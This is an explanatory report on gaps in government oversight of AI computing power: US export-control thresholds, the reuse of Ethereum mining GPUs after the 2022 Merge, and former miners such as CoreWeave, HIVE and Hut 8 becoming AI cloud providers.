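# Repurposed mining hardware and smaller cloud providers as gaps in compute oversight

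## How governments try to oversee AI computing power

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, graphics processors that also suit the arithmetic of AI. Manufacturers sell them as consumer cards for gaming PCs and as much more expensive chips for data centres. Many AI developers rent this hardware instead of buying it. They can rent from hyperscalers, the few very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from neoclouds, newer firms whose main business is renting out GPUs. Some neoclouds started out in proof-of-work mining, which earns cryptocurrency by running repeated calculations.

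Governments, especially the US government, try to oversee advanced AI partly through the hardware it runs on. They want to know who rents this hardware, ask for reports on projects above a certain size, and try to track chips after sale. Such rules are fairly easy to apply to hyperscalers but harder to apply to smaller cloud providers, former miners and dealers in used servers. Much also depends on legal details, such as what counts as an export.

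### Why the hardware

Besides chips, an AI system needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to regulate any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the usual case for choosing chips, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a small number of firms dominate its supply. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained model can pass the file on. A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, so a government with influence over those companies has influence over most new chips. It can use that influence to see who is building advanced AI and to affect who gets to build it.

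How easily AI computing can be detected depends heavily on its scale. The argument that it is detectable assumes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre with a large electricity supply. NVIDIA gives the maximum power of its H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, as 700 watts. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts before cooling, a load that is hard to hide from a power company. A hundred draw up to 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. The argument that chip supply is concentrated has a similar limit, because it applies to the makers of new chips, while any owner of used chips could sell them.

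### Three tools

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty, as in banking, requires a cloud provider to verify who a customer is and who owns it before serving it. The duty suits infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw servers on which customers run their own software, because the provider may know little about what that software does. The US Commerce Department has proposed such a rule for US cloud providers.

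Reporting thresholds mainly bind model developers, who must notify the government when they exceed a number set by law. The threshold can apply to the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers), or to the speed of a cluster of chips, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A threshold on speed can therefore also bind the cluster's owner. In both cases, the government relies on others to calculate the figure and report it honestly.

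Chip tracking places duties on the seller and, later, the owner. Its main tool is the export licence, which a seller needs before sending a powerful chip to certain countries or firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, also required exporters to print the control category of such chips on the commercial invoice, partly to help foreign buyers who resell the chips recognise what they have. These rules are meant to prevent diversion, which means moving a chip to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared at the sale. Some newer proposals would add technical checks on a chip's location.

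### How US law measures a chip

To control powerful chips, BIS needs a definition of "powerful". Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in its October 2023 rule as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By industry convention it counts as two operations, hence the 2. Datasheets normally include that doubling already, so in practice one takes the rate on the datasheet and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers.

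Many AI chips have a shortcut, called sparsity, that skips some of the zeros in a table of numbers. Manufacturers often advertise a chip's speed with sparsity on, but TPP uses the dense rate, which is the speed with it off. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the main version of the H100. According to the hardware guide in the University of Tübingen's *H100*, the rate without sparsity is half that, or about 989 trillion, so the H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits, the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is nearly the same. When different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

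A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (strictly, the area made with modern non-planar transistors). BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise collect a larger number of smaller data-centre chips and end up with the same total power. The October 2023 rule used the two measures to draw these lines:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
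|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the top threshold. For less powerful chips, the category depends on the chip's area. A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in the stricter category, 3A090.a. At 500 square millimetres, its density falls to 4 and it is in 3A090.b. At 800, its density falls to 2.5 and neither category applies.

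BIS required a licence for covered chips going to a long list of countries. It would normally refuse licences for Macau and the D:5 countries (those under a US arms embargo, including China). It would normally approve them for most buyers in the other listed countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

The rules are looser for consumer hardware. The thresholds do not apply to a chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres if its TPP is under 4,800. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more is covered but qualifies for the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception, as do the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b. To use the exception for a shipment to China, the exporter must notify BIS in advance, and BIS has 25 days to object.

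These limits apply to each chip separately. The matching entry for whole computers also depends on whether any single chip inside is over the limit, so a thousand exempt gaming cards in one warehouse remain exempt under these entries.

### Exports, and why renting was not one

The licence requirement applies when a covered chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export mainly as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. A server that travels from California through Singapore to Shanghai is an export to China, despite the stopover. The bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, as when a company in Kuala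 Lumpur sells its servers to another company in the city.

When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Oregon, the server is not exported. In response to a company's 2008 question about this kind of service, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. There were some exceptions, chiefly for a US provider who knows that the service will directly help a missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

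In 2009 this was a sensible reading of rules about goods. It became awkward in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but not their rental. The following spring, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained that a Chinese cloud company could fill a data centre in Virginia with controlled chips, since the chips never left the country. The only available legal basis for intervening was a set of controls on "US persons", which can restrict what American citizens and companies do as well as what they ship. BIS had not extended those controls to cloud services, and they apply only where the person knows whom the service supports. Cloud providers did not have to record where their customers were or which chips they were using, so a provider could stay within the law by not asking.

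In October 2023, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres outside China and invited comments from IaaS providers on customer checks, but it did not restrict rental. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026, was the first rule to do so, and it works by controlling the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre renting out significant compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to a law firm's guide to the rule, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that takes on such customers later can also need a licence, even if its chips stay where they are, because the rule treats the change of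 use as a transfer.

### From chip maker to user

NVIDIA designs the H100 chip, and a contract manufacturer fabricates and packages it. A server maker then builds it into a machine, which commonly holds four or eight H100s. The machine may go straight to a large cloud provider, or it may pass through a distributor and one or more resellers to a smaller one, which rents it by the hour to the user who trains or runs a model on it. Resellers, brokers, shell companies and cloud providers are all intermediaries between the chip's maker and its real user.

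Chip tracking applies to every sale along this path, but each seller deals directly only with the next buyer. For example, the server maker knows the distributor but may know nothing about the company that buys from the distributor's customer two years later.

Customer checks apply only when a cloud provider signs up a renter. They are less effective if that renter is itself a cloud provider that rents the machines out again. They don't cover a company that buys used servers and trains a model in its own building, because that company is not a cloud customer. Reporting thresholds apply to the developer, who could have obtained the hardware in any of these ways.

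### Three ways for oversight to fail

A chip can be in use without any government knowing because the rules don't cover it, because it falls below the threshold, or because regulators fail to detect it. These gaps need different remedies.

A gap in coverage exists when a rule does not apply to an activity, and only new law can close it. Suppose that in early 2023 a cloud company in Norway rents 200 H100s to an ordinary software firm in Shanghai. Nobody has exported anything to China, so nobody needs a licence, and the regulator would have no grounds to act even if it knew every detail.

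A gap below the threshold arises when a rule covers an activity only above a certain size and a particular case is smaller than that. For example, a country might require developers to report any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a start-up rents 64 H100s for thirty days, the chips will perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of the limit, even at their full theoretical speed, which no real training run sustains. Lawmakers may have intended this result to spare small firms the paperwork, and a lower limit would cover many harmless projects along with the few that matter.

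A gap in detection exists when someone breaks a rule and nobody with the power to act notices in time. For example, a reseller in Malaysia might declare fifty H100 servers as equipment for a local university and ship them to Shenzhen. Reexporting them without a licence is plainly illegal, but the law makes little difference if no official visits the university for a year. Another prohibition would add nothing, but more inspectors or better records might help.

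Real cases can be harder to classify. A developer might split one large training project among five clouds to keep each part under a reporting limit. If the law counts the parts together, the developer has broken it and the gap is in detection; if it counts each part separately, the gap lies below the threshold. A bulk sale of exempt gaming cards is a gap in coverage, even though the exemption depends on a numerical limit, because the limit applies to each card individually and no quantity of cards can reach it.

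### Do small providers matter?

Repurposed mining hardware and smaller cloud providers arguably mostly don't create gaps in compute oversight. If training a frontier model takes thousands of data-centre chips in one high-performance cluster, few organisations can do it, and a government that watches the largest sites will see nearly all of them. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters. NVIDIA gives 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's dedicated link to other GPUs, against 128 for a standard PCIe connection, and links between separate buildings are normally slower again. Ten thousand graphics cards scattered over a hundred sites are therefore a poor substitute for ten thousand H100s in one hall.

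The argument's strength depends on the purpose of the oversight, and it is greatest for frontier training. Running a finished model is less demanding, and NVIDIA markets one version of the H100 for language models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), in servers with as few as one GPU. Many such servers can work side by side without a fast link between them, and the November 2026 rule lists both training and running advanced models as reasons for concern. Export controls also differ from reporting rules because they try to limit what a whole country can do. CSET noted that Chinese companies might reach similar performance in aggregate by buying or renting chips that the controls do not cover.

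"Small" is also ambiguous. A provider can be small next to Amazon and still own several thousand H100s in a single building, a cluster worth watching by the argument's own standard.

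## Ethereum's 2022 switch and the graphics cards it left idle

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum, then the largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin, ended the mining of its currency, ether. Several million GPUs had been used for that mining. Their owners could sell them, store them or put them to another use, such as AI. How many ended up in AI matters for oversight because none of the usual controls on new chips would have caught them.

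### What changed that day

Before the switch, Ethereum ran on proof of work, in which computers competed to guess a number that let them add the next block of transactions and earn new ether. A miner's income depended on its hashrate, the number of guesses its machines made per second. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Ethereum's designers feared that a few large mining farms would take over, so they wanted to keep out ASICs, chips that perform only one calculation. They chose a puzzle that relies on fast memory, which graphics cards have.

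The switch, known as the Merge, took effect at 06:42:42 UTC. Ethereum now uses proof of stake. Instead of guessing numbers for the right to confirm transactions, people called validators deposit 32 ether (about $50,000 at the time of the switch). Graphics cards don't help with this, so there was no longer any ether to mine.

Other coins still used proof of work, but mining them paid poorly. *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) reported that an RTX 3090, one of NVIDIA's fastest gaming cards at the time, earned about $0.65 a day in tests with a popular mining service, while the PC running it used $0.96 of electricity. The same card had grossed about $2.80 a day before the Merge.

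### How many cards

Nobody kept a register of mining cards, so every estimate works backwards from something else. The simplest starts from the hashrate. Etherscan's *Ethereum Network Hash Rate Chart* has a peak daily average of 1.13 petahashes per second, or 1.13 × 10¹⁵ guesses, on 13 May 2022. An RTX 3080, a high-end gaming card, made about 100 million guesses per second (100 MH/s), so

1.13 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 11 million cards.

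*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2023) puts the hashrate on 7 September, the week before the Merge, at 874 terahashes per second (TH/s), equivalent to 8.7 million RTX 3080s. The paper gives this as 18.6% below the peak, implying a slightly lower peak of about 1.07 petahashes per second, or 10.7 million cards.

The real number of cards was higher, because many were older and slower. In *Ethereum Emissions*, a study later updated to cover the Merge, McDonald (2021) estimated the network's electricity use by collecting more than 500 benchmarks of mining hardware, working out the energy per guess, and adding the losses in power supplies, buildings and the grid. The estimate for the peak day was 3.3 gigawatts, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6. Without the losses, the GPUs drew about 2.5 gigawatts. Dividing that by 109 watts, the median draw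 per card in one large set of user benchmarks, gives about 23 million cards at the peak, and the same method gives about 18 million by September. The 109-watt figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because the cards that people benchmark may differ from the cards they run. Tom's Hardware made a looser guess about the mix of cards and arrived at a similar figure, "closer to 20 million".

Sales figures give a lower number. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided a consultancy's estimate of miners' spending between late 2020 and early 2022 by the average price of a desktop card, $1,056, to get 14.2 million cards. That leaves out cards bought earlier. It also averages 2.4 million cards a quarter over six quarters, which is hard to reconcile with Peddie's estimate in *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*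 that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 mid-range and high-end cards in the first quarter of 2021. Peddie inferred mining purchases from the number of cards sold per PC, which misses people who mined on a gaming computer.

Some of the hashrate came from ASICs, which are useless for AI, so the number of graphics cards could be lower than the hashrate suggests. The Cambridge researchers found no reliable data on the ASICs' share. The number could also be higher, because NVIDIA had deliberately slowed mining on many of its newer gaming cards, and a given hashrate could take more of them. A fair estimate is 15 to 20 million cards at the time of the Merge, with the combined mining power of about 9 million RTX 3080s. The card count could easily be off by several million.

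### Other coins, resale and storage

Kiffer and colleagues measured how much of Ethereum's mining power moved to other coins. They selected those of the 100 largest proof-of-work coins whose hashrate visibly jumped around the Merge, and added two new coins that had split off from Ethereum to continue mining. The coins use different puzzles, so their raw hashrates are not comparable. An RTX 3060 Ti makes 2.45 guesses on Ergo in the time it takes to make one on Ethereum. The team compared the speeds of twelve popular cards on each main puzzle with their speeds on Ethereum's, then divided each coin's hashrate gain by the highest ratio for its puzzle. This gives a minimum for the Ethereum mining power that moved to each coin.

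| Coin | Hashrate, 7 Sept (TH/s) | Hashrate, 15 Sept (TH/s) | Divided by | Minimum gain (Ethereum TH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 49.67 | 307.99 | 1.14 | 226.60 |
| Ergo | 26.13 | 149.39 | 2.45 | 50.31 |
| EthereumPoW | none | 46.16 | 1 | 46.16 |
| Ravencoin | 3.83 | 18.82 | 0.69 | 21.72 |
| Ethereum Fair | none | 5.93 | 1 | 5.93 |

With the smaller coins included, the gain was at least 358 TH/s, or 41% of Ethereum's hashrate the week before. With median ratios instead of the highest ones, the share is 48%.

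The rush to mine other coins was brief. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022), on DSHR's Blog, quoted a tally showing that 23% of the old mining power was still running a month after the Merge, with the equivalent of 33,000 RTX 3070s shutting down every day. In November, an executive at Luxor, a mining services company, said in CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022) that fewer than 20% of miners had moved to other coins. Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 12% of the old mining power was still in use on 1 March 2023. Income per unit of computation had fallen by 87.7%, and some of the remaining miners said on online forums that they were speculating on a recovery or using the cards to heat their homes.

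Up to 88% of the hashrate had left mining within six months. Hashrate data cannot show where the cards went, because a card that stops mining looks the same in the data whether it is in a gaming PC, in storage or in a server running a language model.

Prices are the best evidence that many cards went on sale. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that miners had been dumping cards on the second-hand market before the switch, and that many models had halved in price since January. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), which charts completed eBay sales, also shows a steep fall. The timing suggests that much of the selling happened before the switch, which was widely expected. Gamers were the obvious buyers after two years of shortages, but the eBay prices do not show who bought the cards.

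Other owners kept their cards. One miner told The Block that unprofitable rigs would be "paused and on hold", and another planned to wait for a better market before selling (*What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?*, 2022). Nobody seems to have counted how many cards were stored or thrown away.

Bitcoin miners took over some of the buildings and power connections that Ethereum miners had used. Bitcoin's hashrate rose by about 20% in the weeks after the Merge, and DSHR's Blog attributed the rise mainly to Bitcoin miners moving into the space that Ethereum rigs had left. Luxor estimated that only about 4% of Bitcoin's hashrate had come over from ether mining in two weeks. The new machines were ASICs, which cannot run AI models.

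### HIVE and Hut 8

Two listed Canadian miners announced that they would use mining cards for AI, and their figures are the most specific evidence of reuse. HIVE had about 38,000 NVIDIA cards, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. They suited AI better than most mining cards because they were professional models: the A4000, A5000 and A6000, made for workstations, and the A40, made for data centres. Some of the A40s were already in a cloud pilot before the Merge. In 2023, Sharp wrote in *HIVE’s Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, a post on the company's blog, that all 38,000 cards were being turned into cloud infrastructure.

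In July 2023 Blockworks put the GPU cloud's revenue at just over $1 million a year. Spread over 38,000 cards, that is less than $30 per card per year, about what an RTX 3090 had grossed in ten days of Ethereum mining. Either most of the cards were not yet rented out or they were earning almost nothing.

Hut 8 repurposed GPUs on an even smaller scale. In August 2022 it installed 180 NVIDIA GPUs at a data centre in British Columbia, to mine ether at first and serve AI and rendering customers later. It owned many more cards, as McDonald notes that it spent $30 million on new GPUs in 2021, enough for between 20,000 and 60,000.

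Both companies later expanded their AI businesses with new chips. Hut 8 launched its GPU rental service in 2024 with 1,000 new H100s in Chicago, and its *Compute* page still listed a fleet of 1,000 H100s in mid-2025. HIVE bought 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips in November 2025, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026). At the end of January 2026, its sites devoted entirely to AI and similar computing used 2.9 of the company's 362 megawatts, and nearly all the rest went to Bitcoin. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Digital Reports $79.1 Million Q1 Revenue as GPU Cloud Services Scale* reports quarterly revenue of $7.1 million from AI and $72.1 million from mining. It also reports a contract that calls for 2,304 GB200s, another new model.

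The former miners that now sell AI computing brought with them mainly their access to power and their experience of running data centres, so their move into AI is not evidence that mining cards do AI work. The new chips they buy pass through the ordinary supply chain, where export controls apply as they would to anyone else's.

### Why mining rigs train large models badly

Ethereum mining required little of a computer's hardware apart from the graphics card. Each card had to hold one data file, about 5 gigabytes by the time of the Merge, and then made guesses independently, so 8 gigabytes of memory was enough. McDonald cites November 2021 statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining rigs, in which a third of the AMD cards were Radeon RX 580s, an 8-gigabyte model first sold in 2017.

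Training needs much more memory. For each parameter, the card stores the weight, a gradient (which way to adjust the weight) and some running averages, about 16 bytes in all with a common method. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. An RTX 3080 normally has 10 gigabytes, an RTX 3090 has 24 and the usual H100 has 80. Two H100s could just hold this model, but it would take at least twelve RTX 3080s.

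Twelve cards then have to exchange data, and mining rigs are bad at this. A typical rig had about six cards, often attached through cheap adapters that used only one of the sixteen lanes on a card's connector. A common PCIe 3.0 lane carries about 1 gigabyte per second in each direction. If six RTX 3080s trained a model of 500 million parameters, small enough for each card to hold a full copy, they would have to average their gradients, about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits, after every step. With the standard method, each card would send about 1.7 gigabytes, which would take about 1.7 seconds, so the cards would spend much of their time waiting. Over the H100's dedicated link, the same exchange would take about 4 milliseconds.

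Data moves even more slowly between rigs. Miners needed only an ordinary internet connection, and the usual gigabit network port is eight times slower than that single lane. McDonald also found that everything in a rig except the GPUs might use as little as 20 watts, which leaves little power for a processor that can prepare training data.

An owner can fix some of this by moving the cards into proper servers, as HIVE planned to do with machines from Supermicro and Dell. HIVE's A40s have 48 gigabytes of memory each and can be linked in pairs. But new servers and networking cost money, and the old cards are still slow. In the mode normally used for training, which multiplies in 16-bit precision and adds in 32-bit, an RTX 3090 performs about 71 trillion operations per second, a fourteenth of an H100's rate.

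Former mining cards are better suited to work that fits on a single card. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up 3.5 gigabytes, so even an 8-gigabyte card can run it. The card's slow connection to the rest of the computer adds a few seconds when the model loads but hardly matters afterwards. The owner can also fine-tune the model, adapting it to a particular task, by freezing the compressed weights and training only a small set of added parameters. Image generation and rendering suit these cards as well. A warehouse of them could serve many users at once, with each card handling its own requests, but it would use more electricity than newer chips for the same work.

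### The cards against the control lines

The Merge happened three weeks before the US introduced its first general controls on AI chips in October 2022. The thresholds based on TPP and performance density followed a year later. The table applies these 2023 thresholds to five cards, with TPP calculated from NVIDIA's published dense speeds.

| Card | Sold for | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
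|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | gaming | 1,904 | 628 | 3.0 | outside, too weak |
| RTX 3090 | gaming | 2,272 | 628 | 3.6 | outside, consumer product |
| A40 | data centres | 2,395 | 628 | 3.8 | 3A090.b |
| A100 | data centres | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | data centres | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

The RTX 3080 would fall outside the controls even if NVIDIA had sold it for data centres. Its TPP is below 2,400, and the controls cover chips between 1,600 and 2,400 only if their density is at least 3.2, which the RTX 3080 does not reach. The RTX 3090 meets both the TPP and density thresholds and is exempt only because it is a gaming card with a TPP under 4,800.

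The A40 uses the same chip design as the RTX 3090 and is only about 5% more powerful by this measure, but the controls cover it because NVIDIA markets it for data centres. It is in the weaker category, which qualifies for the exception for exports notified in advance. The 2022 version of the controls had no category below 4,800, so a miner could have sold A40s abroad without giving notice.

These chip controls did not cover the gaming cards. A dealer could have bought ten thousand used RTX 3090s from bankrupt miners and shipped them to Shenzhen with accurate paperwork, and an inspector would have had no reason under the controls to stop the shipment. Separate bans on particular buyers and uses still applied.

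### How much computing power reached AI

The idle fleet had far less capacity for AI than 8.7 million RTX 3080s, which would have had a total TPP of about 16.6 billion, as much as a million H100s. Mining speed depends mostly on memory, so a card can mine fairly well and still be poor at AI arithmetic. The Radeon RX 580 mined at roughly 30% of the RTX 3080's speed but has about a tenth of its TPP. In the HiveOS statistics, 45% of all cards came from AMD, and most AI software at the time was written for NVIDIA cards.

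The documented transfer is much smaller. HIVE's 38,000 NVIDIA cards supplied 2.8 TH/s, or 0.3% of Ethereum's hashrate just before the Merge, and Hut 8's 180 cards hardly change the total. HIVE's fleet was still large by AI standards. Even if every card had been an A4000, the weakest of the four models, their combined TPP would have matched about 2,900 H100s. But the 2023 revenue figures suggest that only a fraction of the cards were doing paid AI work, and together they could not have trained a model nearly as fast as 2,900 H100s.

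The true share that reached AI was probably higher than 0.3%, perhaps by several times. Kiffer and colleagues mention owners who rented out their cards through online marketplaces, and small buyers could get used RTX 3090s for their own experiments. Neither group published accounts as HIVE and Hut 8 did. There is the least evidence about private resale, which may well have involved more cards than all other routes combined. If even 2% of 18 million cards went to people running AI models, that would be 360,000 cards, more than nine times HIVE's fleet, and it would not be visible in the price charts or the hashrate data.

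## CoreWeave and other mining companies that became AI clouds

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, began by mining ether on graphics cards. It went public in March 2025, so its change from miner to AI cloud is unusually well documented. Several Bitcoin miners have since converted their sites to enter the same business.

### From ether to H100s

In 2016, two natural gas traders, Michael Intrator and Brian Venturo, mined their first Ethereum block with a GPU in their Manhattan office. According to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, they expanded into a garage in suburban New Jersey and at one point ran the largest Ethereum mining operation in the United States. With a third trader, Brannin McBee, they founded Atlantic Crypto in September 2017 and renamed it CoreWeave in December 2019.

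By then, a fall in cryptocurrency prices had left many miners short of money. According to the New York Times article *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street’s A.I. Bellwether* (2025), the founders raised funds to buy as many of the miners' GPUs as possible, betting that AI developers would eventually want them. CoreWeave's early cloud therefore probably relied heavily on former mining hardware. One early enquiry came from someone who needed to run the AI model behind a text adventure game, the kind of work that can suit individual GPUs.

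CoreWeave was already serving AI customers when the Merge ended ether mining in September 2022, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*. It had also begun to move to newer chips, spending around $100 million on H100s that summer. In 2023, Venturo told Runtime that the company had 1,300 customers, up from about 300 a year earlier. Runtime wrote that large AI institutions would probably find CoreWeave's infrastructure insufficient, but Microsoft was its largest customer that year.

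The table draws on CoreWeave's March 2025 *Prospectus* and *2025 Annual Report*. Microsoft's share for 2025 comes from *Primary documents*, an unofficial collection of extracts from the company's filings.

| Year | Data centres | GPUs | Active power | Revenue | Largest customer's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | over 17,000 | about 10 MW | $16 million | 16% |
| 2023 | 10 | over 53,000 | over 70 MW | $229 million | 35% (Microsoft) |
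| 2024 | 32 | over 250,000 | over 360 MW | $1.9 billion | 62% (Microsoft) |
| 2025 | 43 | – | over 850 MW | $5.1 billion | 67% (Microsoft) |

CoreWeave's power per GPU gives a rough idea of its hardware. At the end of 2022, it had about 590 watts for each GPU and that GPU's share of everything else in the building. A single H100 can draw more than that, so most of the fleet must have been smaller cards. Two years later, the figure was about 1,440 watts, and most of the GPUs were from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPUs CoreWeave had in 2022 could have made up at most about 7% of its fleet by the end of 2024.

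CoreWeave has continued to grow in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier, and it raised its forecast for the year to between $13.0 billion and $13.3 billion, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). By the middle of the year it had 1.5 gigawatts of active power and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts the company's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, at about $132.5 billion.

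CoreWeave's future sales depend less on Microsoft than its past sales did. At the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35% of its backlog, whereas one had accounted for 85% a year earlier.

### What Bitcoin miners could convert

Bitcoin miners could not switch their machines to AI work, as CoreWeave did with its early cards. Their machines contain ASICs that insert a trial number into a short piece of data, scramble it twice with the fixed function SHA-256, and check whether the result is low enough to win. The circuits perform the same additions and bit operations in the same order every time. They cannot load another program, and they lack the multipliers and large memory a neural network needs. A Bitcoin chip would score zero on TPP because it does no multiply-accumulate steps.

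Like the former ether miners, Bitcoin miners that become AI clouds mainly reuse their power connections. A new connection for hundreds of megawatts can take years to obtain, and a Bitcoin miner already has one, along with land and substations. At CoreWeave's 2024 ratio of GPUs to power, 100 megawatts would supply about 70,000 GPUs, though newer GPUs often need more power each.

The buildings are less useful for AI. A Bitcoin mine can be little more than a shed with fans, and it can shut down when electricity is expensive. AI servers need steadier power, fast networks and often liquid cooling. CoreWeave, which leases most of its data centres, says it works with their owners to add liquid cooling, denser power equipment and thousands of miles of fibre cable.

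Core Scientific, a US Bitcoin miner, became one of CoreWeave's landlords. By the end of 2024, CoreWeave had contracted for more than 500 megawatts at Core Scientific's sites. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) values the twelve-year deal at $10.2 billion, an average of $850 million a year. CoreWeave agreed to buy the whole company in July 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October.

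IREN, an Australian company with mines in Texas and British Columbia, chose to own the GPUs itself. In November 2025, it announced a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to give Microsoft access to NVIDIA GB300s at Childress, Texas, a site it had developed for Bitcoin mining. Hut 8 has a small GPU cloud of its own but has moved towards leasing data centers to other companies. In December 2025, it announced a 15-year, $7 billion lease with the neocloud Fluidstack for 245 megawatts at a new campus in Louisiana.

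Whether a company owns chips or leases out space affects whether it has to answer to regulators. A rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers would apply to CoreWeave and IREN, which rent out computing. It would not normally apply to Core Scientific as a landlord, even though Core Scientific controls the building and knows how much electricity its tenant uses. The power company also knows about sites of this size, and so do shareholders if the owner is publicly listed.

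### A few giants and many small firms

There is no official register of neoclouds, and market researchers define them differently. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that rates GPU clouds, listed 209 providers in November 2025, up from 169 in March, but its list includes hyperscalers as well as neoclouds. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in late 2025 that neocloud revenue had roughly tripled in a year and would exceed $23 billion for 2025. CoreWeave's $5.1 billion would be about 22% of that.

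Estimating the neoclouds' share of GPU capacity is harder because the same chips can be counted twice. GPUs that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave count toward the neoclouds' share if sorted by owner, but toward the hyperscalers' share if sorted by user. Microsoft may then use them to serve its own customers. The choice of method makes a large difference because two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue came from Microsoft.

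Providers in the sector vary enormously in size. In January 2026, HIVE's dedicated AI sites used about one five-hundredth of the power that CoreWeave had active six months later. HIVE is easy to study because it is publicly traded, but many other providers are private and publish neither their GPU counts nor their revenue. It is therefore hard to tell from the sector's totals how much computing power the smallest firms own.

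### Borrowing against GPUs

CoreWeave could grow so quickly because it persuaded lenders to accept GPUs and customer contracts as collateral. It arranged its first large loan of this kind, for $2.3 billion, in July 2023. This was a delayed-draw term loan, meaning the lenders committed a total sum and CoreWeave drew on it as it bought equipment.

A customer first signs a take-or-pay contract, which requires payment whether or not the customer uses the GPUs. The customer typically pays 15 to 25% of the contract's value in advance, and CoreWeave orders the servers at about the same time. A separate subsidiary borrows most of the money for the servers. The lenders take a claim on the servers and on the customer's payments, which repay the loan over several years. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, an essay by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that the first loan covered about 70% of the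 value of its collateral, which would make the servers worth a little over $3 billion.

Chips lose value quickly, so the lenders wanted their money back before the collateral became worth less than the debt. Each quarter, the subsidiary had to repay the largest of three sums: a scheduled instalment, the amount needed to bring the debt into line with expected contract income and, from January 2025, the amount needed to bring it into line with the servers' depreciated price. If it sold servers that had no customer contract, it had to put all the net proceeds towards the loan. The interest rate was about 9.6 percentage points above a standard US benchmark.

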